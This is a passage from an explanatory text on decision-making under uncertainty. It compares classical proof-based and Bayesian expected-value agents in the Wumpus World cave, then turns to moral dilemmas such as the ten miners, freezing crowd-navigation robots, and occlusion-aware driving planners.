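Continuous quantities do not meet this condition. Chiarandini gives the example of a temperature that is equally likely to be anywhere between 18 and 26 degrees. Any exact value, such as 20.5, has probability 0, so "the temperature is not exactly 20.5" has probability 1 even though it cannot be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bayesians also disagree about whether a rational agent may give probability 0 or 1 to something that could have been otherwise. In a finite problem such as the cave, an agent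 meets the condition if it gives no such probabilities before its first observation.

Once a share reaches 0 or 1, it stays there, because new observations never undo a proof. Any other share can rise or fall, as the share for [3,1] did.

A Bayesian agent can therefore derive everything that a classical agent can prove, if it has enough computing power to count the possible states. It could also follow the classical rule by entering a square only if the share of possible states with a pit there is 0.

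### From shares to a choice

To choose an action, an agent needs to know how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as well as the share of possible states in which the action succeeds. Chiarandini illustrates this with a traveller deciding how early to leave for the airport. The chance of catching the flight is 4% if the traveller leaves 25 minutes before it, 70% with 90 minutes, 95% with 120 minutes and 99.99% with 1,440 minutes, which means a night in the terminal. Logic alone is of little help. The traveller might be able to prove that 25 minutes is enough if there is no accident on the bridge, it doesn't rain and the tyres hold, but cannot prove that those conditions will be met. The probabilities alone don't settle the question either, since the highest one requires the night in the terminal. The traveller also has to decide how bad it would be to miss the flight, compared with waiting.

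*Expected value* combines the two. For each option, the agent multiplies the payoff in each consistent state by that state's share of the total weight, then adds up the results:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{s \in C} P(s \mid C) \times \text{payoff}(a, s).$$

Here $a$ is the option, and $\text{payoff}(a, s)$ is what the agent gets by choosing it if $s$ is the actual state. Losses count as negative payoffs. The Bayesian rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

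Suppose the traveller assigns a loss of 1 to each minute of leaving early and a loss of 500 to missing the flight. The expected loss is then 90 + 0.30 × 500 = 240 for leaving 90 minutes ahead and 120 + 0.05 × 500 = 145 for leaving 120 minutes ahead. The other two options have expected losses of 505 and about 1,440, so the traveller should leave 120 minutes ahead.

Laplace calls the same quantity "mathematical hope". If Paul wins two francs for heads on the first coin throw, or five francs for heads only on the second, his mathematical hope is 2 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/4 = 2.25 francs, which is also the fair price for playing.

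The payoffs have to measure how much each outcome matters to the agent, and money often doesn't. Laplace considers a player with 100 francs who stakes 50 of them on a fair coin. The average result is still 100 francs, but a franc is worth more to someone who has few of them. Under a rule Laplace takes from Daniel Bernoulli, taking the gamble is only as good for the player as having 87 francs for certain. Decision theorists call payoffs that account for this *utilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility theory as having three components: a utility for each consequence, a probability for each event, and a norm that ranks options by combining them. Each rival theory rejects at least one of these.

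In the cave, the points serve as utilities. Death costs 1,000 points, so in the blocked position the risk of dying on the next step lowers the expected value of entering [2,2] by about 862 points and that of entering [1,3] or [3,1] by about 310. An agent that has to enter one of the three squares, and has nothing further to gain from any of them, should therefore choose [1,3] or [3,1]. If it can leave the cave instead, the choice also depends on how much it could gain by going on.

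## Optional danger: when a risky step may be declined

An agent that can leave the cave has to compare each risky step with leaving. Let $G$ be what it gains if it survives the step, $L$ what it loses if it dies, and $p$ its chance of dying, which is the share of consistent states with a pit in that square. Leaving scores 0. Stepping forward has an expected value of $(1-p)G - pL$, which is above 0 exactly when

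$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *risk threshold*, the chance of death at which stepping and leaving are worth the same. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 1/10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $G$ to $L$, so doubling both does not change it.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the doctor treats if the probability of disease is above $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ the harm of treating a healthy one. Leaving the cave is like treating, because the agent saves $L$ if there is a pit ahead and loses $G$ if there isn't. Substituting $L$ for $B$ and $G$ for $H$ gives $G/(G+L)$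 again.

The formula assumes that $G$ and $L$ do not depend on $p$. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors often break this assumption by counting one risk twice. If a patient has had a blood clot and "disease" means a second one, the chance of a second clot enters the calculation both as the probability of disease and as part of the harm. They propose treating the diagnosis as certain and putting the threshold on the chance of a second clot. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of second clots, and both harms count equally, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. An agent in the cave would make the same mistake if it reduced $G$ to allow for the chance of dying on this step, because $p$ already covers that chance.

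Declining can be right even when it is certain not to be the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a case from Jackson (1991). Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In every consistent state, either B or C would do better than A. But the gain from a full cure is tiny compared with the loss from a death, so the threshold is close to 0. The risk with either B or C is 1/2, so Jill should prescribe A.

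### One position, two agents

In the cave, the agent has felt no breeze in [1,1] and a breeze in [2,1], and it has not yet visited [1,2]. Under a simplified scoring scheme, surviving a step into [1,3], [2,2] or [3,1] ends the game with 1,000 points, dying scores −1,000, leaving scores 0 and moves don't affect the score. The threshold is then 1/2.

Both agents go to [1,2] first, as in *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning*. The classical agent goes there because it can prove the square safe. The Bayesian agent loses nothing by going there, and it would rather leave than enter [2,2] or [3,1] now, because each has a 56% chance of containing a pit.

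The breeze in [2,1] means that at least one of [2,2] and [3,1] holds a pit, which has a weight of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. [1,2] has no breeze only if [1,3] and [2,2] are clear and [3,1] holds the pit, which has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The chance of no breeze in [1,2] is therefore 0.128 / 0.36, or 0.356. Without a breeze there, both agents can prove [1,3] and [2,2] safe, and each collects 1,000 points.

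The agent feels a breeze and is in the blocked position with the remaining probability of 0.644. The classical agent leaves with 0 points. The Bayesian agent calculates a risk of 0.31 in [1,3], which is below the threshold, and steps in. The expected value of that step is 0.69 × 1,000 − 0.31 × 1,000, or about 379 points.

- Classical average: 0.356 × 1,000 = 356 points, with no deaths.
- Bayesian average: 356 + 0.644 × 379 = 600 points, with a death in 0.644 × 0.31 = 20% of plays.

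The Bayesian agent's 20% death rate equals the original pit density because the agent dies in exactly those caves where [1,3] holds a pit. A pit there always causes a breeze in [1,2], and the agent responds to that breeze by entering [1,3].

The Bayesian agent scores 244 points more per play and loses one life in five to get them. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of death, and only the Bayesian agent's behaviour responds to it:

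| Cost of death | Risk threshold | Bayesian agent in the blocked position | Bayesian average | Bayesian deaths | Classical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | enters [1,3] | 600 | 20% | 356 |
| 2,000 | 33% | enters [1,3] | 400 | 20% | 356 |
| 3,000 | 25% | leaves | 356 | 0% | 356 |
| 10,000 | 9% | leaves | 356 | 0% | 356 |

The switch happens at a penalty of about 2,222 points. At 10,000, the penalty in the Maryland slides, the threshold is 1/11 and the two agents play identically. An agent that still entered [1,3] at that penalty would average −1,200.

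The gain matters just as much. In the textbook game, an agent that survives in [1,3] continues from there, and the gold may still be out of reach or in a pit, so $G$ is the average score from that point on. With a penalty of 1,000 for death, the step is worth taking only if $G$ is above 450.

### When death costs more and more

As $L$ grows and $G$ stays fixed, the threshold $G/(G+L)$ falls towards 0, so any square with a positive chance of a pit eventually becomes too dangerous. In the limit, the agent accepts only squares with zero risk, which are the ones it can prove safe, so the Bayesian rule becomes the classical rule.

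Because the cave is finite, a large enough finite penalty makes the Bayesian agent refuse every square it cannot prove safe. The least likely state has pits in all 15 squares and a weight of $0.2^{15}$, about 1 in 30.5 billion. If a square holds a pit in even one consistent state, its probability of holding a pit is at least that high. For a gain of 1,000 points, any penalty above about 30.5 trillion points is therefore enough.

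A penalty of 3,000 is enough to justify refusing a risk of 31%. The classical rule refuses every risk, even one in 30 billion, which is justified only if death is billions of times worse than the prize is good. Some designers may want that, but planners have often wanted a different rule. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes a branch of planning that aims for high expected utility and drops the requirement that a plan be guaranteed to reach its goal.

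An infinite penalty gives every risky step an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent can no longer tell a 31% risk from an 86% one. This does no harm as long as the agent can leave instead of taking a risky step.

The two rules agree in the limit only under two assumptions. The first is the earlier condition that every consistent state has some weight. Without it, the agent might enter a square that it can't prove safe, however large the penalty. The second is that a safe option exists. *9.1 Probability*, a textbook section on reasoning under uncertainty, warns that an agent in the real world cannot avoid gambling, because doing nothing is risky too. If leaving also kills the agent with probability $q$, the threshold becomes $(G+qL)/(G+L)$, which tends to $q$ as $L$ grows. Even an agent with an extreme fear of death should then enter a square that is less likely to kill it than leaving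 is.

### What depends only on the possible states

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies plans that reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a forbidden state with probability 0. Whether such a plan exists depends only on which states the agent considers possible, not on how likely it thinks each one is. If two agents consider the same states possible, either both have such a plan or neither does, even if one thinks a pit is 99% likely and the other 1%.

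Reaching a goal with probability 1 is slightly weaker than being guaranteed to reach it. Suppose a robot has to open a sticky door, and each push has a 10% chance of working. No fixed number of pushes guarantees success, but if the robot keeps pushing, the chance that the door stays shut forever is 0. The same is true for any fixed chance above 0, even one in a thousand.

Junges and colleagues use this to build a *shield*, a filter that blocks any action that could take a learning agent out of the region from which it can still succeed. Building it requires knowing where each action can lead, but not the probabilities or rewards. The agent can then choose among the allowed actions by expected value, applying the Bayesian rule within limits set by the classical one. This suits a designer who knows what can happen but has poor estimates of how often.

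The exact probabilities matter again when an agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success but never reach it. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (2015) studies machines that read a fixed sequence of inputs and move at random between states, like an agent that follows a plan without observing anything. In one example, changing a single probability $x$ affects how well the best plans can do, even though the possible moves stay the same. No sequence succeeds more than half the time when $x = 1/2$, but for any $x$ above 1/2, there are sequences whose probability of success is arbitrarily close to 1.

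### What a look is worth

An agent can often make an observation before deciding whether to take a risk or leave. The *value of information* is how much an observation raises the agent's expected score, before subtracting any penalty for making it. Foo and Chang (2026) apply the idea in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* to doctors deciding whether to order another test or act on what they know. Their rule is to order the test only if the expected reduction in losses from wrong decisions outweighs the test's expense, delay and discomfort. To apply the rule exactly, they start from the last available test and work backwards, because the value of each test depends on what the doctor could do afterwards.

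They tried this on four sets of patient records, covering breast tumours, heart disease, diabetes and deaths in intensive care. The best stage to stop at differed between sets, and the model with the best predictions did not always indicate the best time to act. However, the stages were partly artificial. In the intensive care data, age and sex came last, after the laboratory results, even though hospitals record them at admission.

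An observation is worth something only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent in [1,2] could not feel breezes. It would still estimate a 20% risk in [1,3], so with a 1,000-point penalty for death it would step in and average 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600 points. The Bayesian agent averages the same when it can feel the breeze. It enters [1,3] either way, so feeling the breeze is worth nothing to it. Going to [1,2] was still worthwhile, but only because the agent can reach [1,3] from there.

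When the penalty for death is 10,000 points, a Bayesian agent that cannot feel the breeze leaves and scores 0. One that can feel it averages 356, because it goes on when there is no breeze. The observation is therefore worth 356 points, and the agent should be willing to give up as many as that to get it. When the penalty is 3,000, the agent averages 200 without the observation and 356 with it, so the observation is worth 156. For the classical agent, it is worth 356 at any penalty, because without it the agent never goes on.

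Looking does not reduce the average risk. Before the visit to [1,2], the chance of a pit in [1,3] is 20%. Afterwards, there is a 35.6% chance that it falls to 0 and a 64.4% chance that it rises to 31%, so the average is still 20%. Foo and Chang use this property to check medical models: if patients' estimated risks tend to drift in one direction as test results arrive, the estimates are inconsistent with each other. The agent benefits from looking because it can then treat safe caves and dangerous caves differently.

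The same method can calculate the value of a hint. Suppose someone offers to tell the agent in the blocked position whether [1,3] holds a pit. If it doesn't, the agent enters and gains 1,000 points. If it does, the other two squares each have a 56% risk, so the agent leaves. The agent averages 690 points with the hint. Without it, the average is 379 if dying loses 1,000 points and 0 if dying loses 10,000, so the hint is worth about 310 points in the first case and 690 in the second. A classical agent can prove that the answer *might* reveal a safe route, but it can't work out how likely that is, so it can't decide how many points to give up for the hint.

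### How small risks add up

If each step has an independent risk $p$, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. At 1% per step, an agent survives 100 steps only 37% of the time, so an agent that treated such steps as proved safe would die on nearly two 100-step journeys in three. To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 steps, it would have to limit the risk of each step to about 0.01%. Steps that are proved safe add no risk, however many the agent takes.

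An agent can also go wrong by weighing each step's risk separately against the final prize. Suppose two squares, each with an independent 31% risk of death, lie between the agent and 1,000 points, and dying loses 1,000. Each risk alone is below the 50% threshold, but the agent survives both squares only 48% of the time, so setting out is worth about −49 points.

The threshold formula gives the right answer if $G$ is the value of the position that the step leads to. After the first square, the agent would face one more step worth 379 points. The threshold for the first step is therefore 379 / (379 + 1,000), or 27.5%, so a risk of 31% is too high. In the real cave the risks are not independent, so the agent also has to update them after every step. For example, surviving in [1,3] lowers the risk in [3,1] to 20%.

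Risks also add up over a series of games. An agent that plays ten caves from the position in the worked example, and enters [1,3] whenever it feels a breeze in [1,2], survives all ten only 11% of the time. If death ends the series, an agent that dies loses 1,000 points plus everything it would have scored later. The step into [1,3] is worth taking only while that total loss is below 2,222 points, so the later caves must be worth less than 1,222 points.

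One remaining cave is worth 600 points. Two are worth 600 + 0.8 × 600 = 1,080, and three are worth 600 + 0.8 × 1,080 = 1,464. The Bayesian agent should therefore take the risk only in the last three caves. In earlier caves it should leave when blocked, as a classical agent would, because the remaining caves are worth too much to risk.

### How sure an agent must be when it acts

Designers sometimes find it easier to set a maximum failure rate than to assign a utility to death. Boutilier and colleagues mention judging a robot this way, by whether it reaches its goal with sufficient probability and avoids disasters with near certainty. Such a target also restricts the beliefs on which the agent can act because, by a theorem of Zamir and Moses, its average belief when it acts equals its success rate.

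The worked example fits the theorem. With a penalty of 1,000 for death, the Bayesian agent steps into a new square in every play. In 35.6% of plays it is certain that the square is safe, and in the other 64.4% it is 69% confident. Its average confidence is 0.356 + 0.644 × 0.69 = 0.80, which matches its 80% survival rate.

The theorem limits how often an agent can act in doubt. If an agent's doubt is defined as one minus its belief, its average doubt when it acts equals its failure rate. If its doubt were above $\varepsilon$ on more than a fraction $\delta$ of the occasions when it acts, those occasions alone would make the failure rate exceed $\delta\varepsilon$. So an agent that fails no more than $\delta\varepsilon$ of the time must have a belief of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of those occasions. For example, an agent with a 1% failure rate must be at least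 50% confident at least 98% of the time, and at least 98% confident at least half the time.

None of this requires the agent's confidence to reach the target on most occasions. Zamir and Moses construct cases in which it almost never does. Suppose an agent must be right 95% of the time, and its evidence leaves it 94.95% confident on 99% of occasions and certain on the other 1%. Its average confidence is 95%, so it meets the target. The Bayesian agent in the cave is a less extreme case. It would satisfy a rule that allows death in at most 20% of plays but break a rule against ever taking a risk above 20%.

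An agent can raise its success rate by holding back when its belief is low. In the example where Alice wants Bob to fire with her, he does so in 99% of the cases in which she fires. If she held her fire whenever she received a "no", that figure would rise to 99.9%, and she would still fire 99.1% of the time. In the cave, the agent would give up much more by holding back. If the Bayesian agent refused to step after a breeze in [1,2], its survival rate per step would rise from 80% to 100%, but it would step in only 36% of plays, and its average score would fall from 600 to 356. A limit on failures per action does not account for what the agent loses by not acting, so a designer who sets one also has to specify how much success is worth.

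The theorem requires the condition to be independent of the agent's choice, given what the agent knows. Zamir and Moses give an example where this independence fails. An agent chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to act, and the condition is that it does *not* act. Its belief in the condition is 1/2 when it chooses, yet the condition is false every time it acts. Pits don't cause this problem because they are in place before the agent decides where to step.

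A threshold for each act is stricter than a target for the average. Under the same independence condition, an agent whose belief is at least 95% *every* time it acts will be right at least 95% of the time, but an agent can also meet that average while sometimes acting on a weaker belief. Zamir and Moses compare the threshold to the standard for a judge, who may convict each defendant only if that defendant's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. A court that only had to be right on average could convict a few people it believed innocent, as long as it was sure enough about the rest.

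## Forced danger: when no option can be proved safe

Suppose someone seals the exit while the agent is in the blocked position, and the cave is about to flood. The agent can enter [1,3], [2,2] or [3,1], or it can wait and drown. To keep the comparison simple, we assume that the agent escapes if it survives its next step.

The classical rule allows none of these options, because the agent can't prove that any of the three squares is clear and can prove that waiting is fatal. Its next action depends on what its designer chose for such cases. If it stands still whenever it lacks a proof, it always dies. If it picks a square at random, its chance of dying is the average of the three shares. The Bayesian agent enters one of the outer squares.

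| What the agent does | Chance of death |
|---|---|
| Waits | 100% |
| Enters [2,2] | 86% |
| Picks one of the three squares at random | 49% |
| Enters [1,3] or [3,1] | 31% |

Picking at random can never be safer than picking the option with the lowest risk of death, because the risk of a random pick is the average of the risks of all the options. In the version with exactly three pits, which *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* uses for this forced choice, an agent dies 47% of the time if it picks at random and 28% of the time if it makes the best pick.

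An agent without a safe option can sometimes create one. *Logical agents* calls this "coercion" and gives an example from the full game. The agent in [1,1] smells the wumpus, so it cannot prove either neighbouring square safe, and it shoots its arrow straight ahead. The square ahead is then safe, because the wumpus either was there and is now dead or was never there. An arrow does nothing to a pit, so the agent in the sealed cave has to choose between the squares as they are.

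### Rules that leave the squares tied

Several decision rules do without shares. They compare what each option would do in each consistent state:

| Pits in | Weight | Enter [1,3] | Enter [2,2] | Enter [3,1] | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2,2] only | 0.128 | survives | dies | survives | dies |
| [1,3] and [3,1] | 0.032 | dies | survives | dies | dies |
| [1,3] and [2,2] | 0.032 | dies | dies | survives | dies |
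| [2,2] and [3,1] | 0.032 | survives | dies | dies | dies |
| all three | 0.008 | dies | dies | dies | dies |

The *worst-case rule* chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Every column contains a death, so all four options tie, and the rule ranks a step that might save the agent no higher than certain drowning.

The state-by-state comparison, known as *dominance*, rules out waiting, since each square saves the agent in some state and waiting never does. As before, dominance cannot rank the squares.

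Minimising regret, meaning how much worse the agent does than it could have done in the actual state, doesn't help either, because each square is fatal in some state where another square would have been safe. A finer worst-case rule could break ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It would favour the outer squares, which are each fatal in three rows, over [2,2], which is fatal in four. But this amounts to counting rows with equal weight, so the agent would still be using shares, and equal shares are poor ones.

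Picking at random makes sense in one situation, when an enemy who knows the agent's method placed the pits but had to leave at least one of the three squares clear. The enemy would put a pit in [1,3] if the agent always entered it, but an agent that picks at random survives at least a third of the time, wherever the pits are. If there is no enemy and pits occur independently, picking at random lowers the chance of survival by 18 percentage points compared with entering [1,3].

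### A higher penalty no longer brings agreement

When the agent could leave the cave, a high enough penalty for death made the Bayesian agent behave like the classical one. Sealing the exit reverses this. In terms of the gain $G$, the loss $L$ and the risk $p$, the expected value of entering a square is

$$G - p(G+L).$$

Since $G$ and $L$ are the same for all three squares, the square with the lowest risk has the highest expected value whatever the penalty for death. Its advantage over a random pick, which ignores the shares, is about $0.184(G+L)$, so it grows with the penalty. With a gain of 1,000 points, the advantage is 368 points if the penalty is 1,000 and 2,023 points if it is 10,000.

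If some squares led to better prospects than others, the Bayesian agent might accept a slightly higher risk to reach them. As $L$ grows, those prospects matter less, and the agent eventually chooses the square with the lowest risk. The classical agent can't follow that rule because it doesn't quantify risk.

An infinite penalty for death does no harm while the agent can leave, but when no option can be proved safe, neither the Bayesian agent using it nor the classical agent can choose between the options. The Bayesian agent has to compare the chances of death directly or use a large but finite penalty.

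### Proof first, shares second

The usual fix is to give the classical agent a second rule for these positions. It still takes an option it can prove safe, but if there is none, it takes the option that is fatal in the smallest share of possible states. In the sealed cave, this agent dies 31% of the time, like the Bayesian agent. When the exit is open, it leaves, because leaving is provably safe, and it averages 356 points, the same as the purely classical agent in the earlier example.

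Such an agent goes beyond classical reasoning when it chooses a square, even though the shares it compares are provable. Given the textbook's rules for placing pits, it is a theorem that [2,2] holds a pit in 86% of cases and [1,3] in 31%. But the theorem is about the whole set of consistent states, and the agent has to enter a square in just one of them. To conclude that a square is better to enter because it is fatal in a smaller share of states, the agent needs the premise that *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* calls the Bayesian axiom. *Logical agents* makes the same distinction. In propositional logic an agent can only hold a fact to be true, false or unknown, so to rank three unknown squares it needs the degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that probability theory provides.

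The two rules reduce to one. If every consistent state has some weight, only provably safe options have a share of 0, so "proof first, then the lowest share" means "always the lowest share". An agent that follows this rule is a Bayesian agent that puts surviving the next step above everything else. It keeps some of the classical agent's protection against bad weights. When it can prove an option safe, an error in the weights can't lead it into a pit, and it relies on them only when it would otherwise have to guess.

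In the blocked position, the agent doesn't need an accurate pit density to identify the safer squares. At a density of $d$, the caves with a pit in [2,2] have a combined weight of $d$, and those with a pit in [1,3] have a combined weight of $d^2(2-d)$. The first exceeds the second by $d(1-d)^2$, which is positive for any density between 0 and 1, so the outer squares are safer provided that pits occur independently and with the same probability in every square.

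A more serious weakness is that the combined rule looks only one step ahead. Suppose an agent can either walk through a one-way door into the sealed cave or enter a square with a 5% risk and then go home. The agent takes the door because that step is provably safe, and then faces a 31% risk. A Bayesian agent that plans ahead accepts the 5% risk instead. One way to fix the classical part of the rule is to count a step as safe only if it leaves the agent with another provably safe option. An agent using this stricter test still needs shares if it starts with no such step, as it does when it is already inside the cave.

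### Ten miners

Ethicists have long discussed choices of this kind. In a well-known case, ten miners are stuck underground, all of them in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take the example from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). These are the outcomes:

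| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | all ten live | all ten drown |
| Block B | all ten drown | all ten live |
| Block neither | nine live | nine live |

A strict ban on acting without proof of safety doesn't help the rescuers choose, because blocking a shaft might kill ten people and blocking neither certainly kills one. Unlike in the sealed cave, the worst-case rule clearly favours one option here. The rescuers can prove that blocking neither shaft saves exactly nine people, while blocking either one might save none.

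A Bayesian who counts every life equally compares averages. If the miners are in A in a share $q$ of the consistent states, blocking A saves $10q$ miners on average and blocking neither saves 9. The Bayesian therefore blocks A if $q$ is above 0.9, blocks B if it is below 0.1, and otherwise blocks neither. With no evidence favouring either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, so both rules recommend blocking neither. The rules differ when the evidence is strong. At $q = 0.99$, the worst-case rule still recommends blocking neither, which means one certain death, although blocking A carries only a 1% chance of ten deaths, or a tenth of a death on average.

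Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft, and find that this leads to a paradox. It also seems true that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, and block B if the miners are in B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the starting point.

One response is *objectivism*, the view that people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those they don't know. An objectivist gives up the claim that the rescuers should block neither. G. E. Moore defended such judgements by saying that people may be justified in calling an act right if it is probably the best one. That defence doesn't help here, because the rescuers are certain that blocking neither is not the best act.

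*Subjectivism* makes the right act depend on what the agent knows, so the rescuers ought to block A only if they know that the miners are there. This is close to the classical agent's rule of acting on determined facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that subjectivism cannot account for advice. If someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A", that person is disagreeing with them, not describing what the rescuers' evidence supports.

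Evidence can even change which option has a guaranteed result. In another version, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal A, sending all the water into B. If they put sandbags at A, the bags will give way and the water will divide evenly. Blocking A is now certain to save nine miners, while blocking neither risks all ten lives.

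Kolodny and MacFarlane resolve the paradox by denying that modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid for ordinary "if" sentences. Their argument does not undermine the classical agent's proofs about pits, which contain no "ought", but it does show the limits of using reasoning by cases to choose an act. The agent can rely on a plan that works in every case, but if the best plan differs from case to case, it still has to find a plan.

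### Three drugs

The earlier case of Jill, the doctor, has the same structure. She should prescribe drug A even though she knows that either B or C would work better. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) defends a theory that judges acts by their probable results. According to *Being Fully Excused*, a paper on moral excuses, Jill's case has convinced many philosophers that objectivism about moral obligation is false.

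How sure Jill must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that a cure is worth 100 points, relief 90, and death −10,000. Jill should then switch to B only if she is more than 99.9% sure that it is the cure, whereas the miners' rescuers needed just 90%. Under the worst-case rule, she should prescribe A, however sure she is, unless B is proved to be the cure.

Unlike the sealed cave, both cases have a middle option with a known, tolerable result. If drug A runs out and the complaint becomes fatal without treatment, Jill is in the agent's position. She can't prove that either remaining drug is safe, and they rank equally under the worst-case rule. If a half-legible label makes it 70% likely that B is the cure, she should prescribe B, but she needs a rule that uses shares to reach that choice.

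### Robots that freeze

Robots that move among people can run out of provably safe options in an ordinary corridor. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a workable path typically exists even then. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, explains that planners that put safety first draw danger zones around pedestrians so large that the zones block every route, and describes the problem as still unsolved.

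Trautman and Krause argue that the robot freezes mainly because its planner predicts people's paths as if the robot weren't there, and that uncertainty in the predictions has little to do with it. People make room for a robot, much as they do for each other, so the planner should predict both together. On this account, giving a classical planner probabilities would not fix the main fault, but adding the premise that people make room would rule out many of the predicted collisions. That premise doesn't help with hazards such as pits, which don't move out of the robot's way.

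*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) measured the problem in simulation. A robot had to cross a three-by-three-metre arena containing 11 to 21 moving pedestrians. The paper compared two ways of controlling it. The ORCA planner works out geometrically which velocities avoid every collision, and the robot tends to stop when no such velocity exists. The other method was a policy that had learned by trial and error among 11 to 16 pedestrians. With 11 pedestrians, ORCA reached the goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs and the learned policy in 96.2%. With 21, ORCA's rate fell to 74.8% and the learned policy's to 86.4%, although ORCA had access to everyone's exact position and velocity.

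Part of the learned policy's advantage came from its training penalty for getting close to people, which the researchers scaled down as the crowd grew. Otherwise the penalty would rise with every nearby pedestrian, and a dense crowd could make any movement look bad. Without the scaling, the rate with 21 pedestrians was 80.4%. Two older learned methods managed only 12.0% and 9.8%, so learning alone was not enough. Even the best policy was not safe in the classical sense. It reached the goal in over 99% of runs, so in the densest crowd it must have hit someone on the way in roughly one run in eight.

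Another response is to relax the definition of "safe" until some option meets it. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a robot in a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking. With ten people, it kept about a metre away from everyone and had no collisions. Above about 20, it could no longer find a route that stayed outside each person's 1.2-metre personal zone, so it accepted smaller gaps to keep moving. With 50 people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. A robot like this ranks its options by how badly they break the safety rule, which may not match how likely they are to hurt someone.

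### Past a blind corner

Drivers face a similar choice when they can't see what is coming. Kolodny and MacFarlane note that nobody ought to speed through a blind country intersection, even if it is very probably empty and speeding through an empty one would be best. If the worst possible outcome were a splash from a mud puddle, speeding through might be the right choice, even though the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes would be the same.

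This problem occurs in practice. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in which another road user was hidden from view: a car behind a bus in October 2023, a cyclist behind a delivery truck in February 2024, and a turning car behind an SUV in April 2024. The reports mention only minor injuries and assign no blame.

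One approach is to assume that a road user could emerge from any hidden area at top speed at any moment, and to avoid every place that person could reach. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, judged the resulting behaviour often too conservative. Planners that weigh the probabilities were less conservative but gave no guarantee of safety. A car can usually avoid the danger of a blind corner by slowing down, with only a delay. But stopping isn't always safe, because other vehicles may hit a stationary car.

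Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, compared such methods in a driving simulator, with pedestrians stepping out from behind a parked truck. Their controller uses simulated runs to estimate the car's chance of staying safe over the next ten seconds, and intervenes only if that chance falls below a target of 90% or 95%. A "worst-case" controller brakes whenever the estimated risk is above zero, however small it is. OA-MPC plans around every position that a hidden pedestrian walking at up to 1 m/s could reach. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision, and the average travel time:

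| Start | Wang and colleagues | Brakes at any risk | OA-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 94%, 38.3 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 82%, 27.5 s |

The controller that weighed the risk took between a quarter and a half less time than the one that braked at any risk. Their safety figures are too close to separate, because the difference between 98% and 100% is one collision in 50 runs. OA-MPC collided despite its safety proofs because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the proofs relied on a slightly inaccurate model of the car's own motion. The probabilistic controller also had an advantage, because its risk estimates came from the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals it faced in the test.

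Nyberg and colleagues' planner looks for the best route through the future it estimates to be most likely, in which nobody emerges from the hidden area. But it keeps a route only if, at each stage, the car could still brake to a stop without hitting anyone who might be there. Under this stricter form of the classical rule, every step must leave a provably safe option, so a car that follows it doesn't drive itself into a forced danger.

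In a simulated test of the planner, a car approached a hill crest where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. At its target speed of 15 m/s, the car needed 22.5 metres to stop even if it braked at once. A version of the planner that considered only visible traffic kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. A version with a separate safety check stopped in time, but also braked hard when the road was empty, then sped up and had to slow again. The combined planner eased off early and could stop if necessary.

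Its guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state, its sensors detect everything in view, and hidden drivers obey the traffic rules. The planner optimises for a single prediction, so it doesn't yet weigh different futures by their probability. The researchers propose adding these weights while still requiring that the car can always stop.

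## Results and computing costs in Wumpus World and Minesweeper

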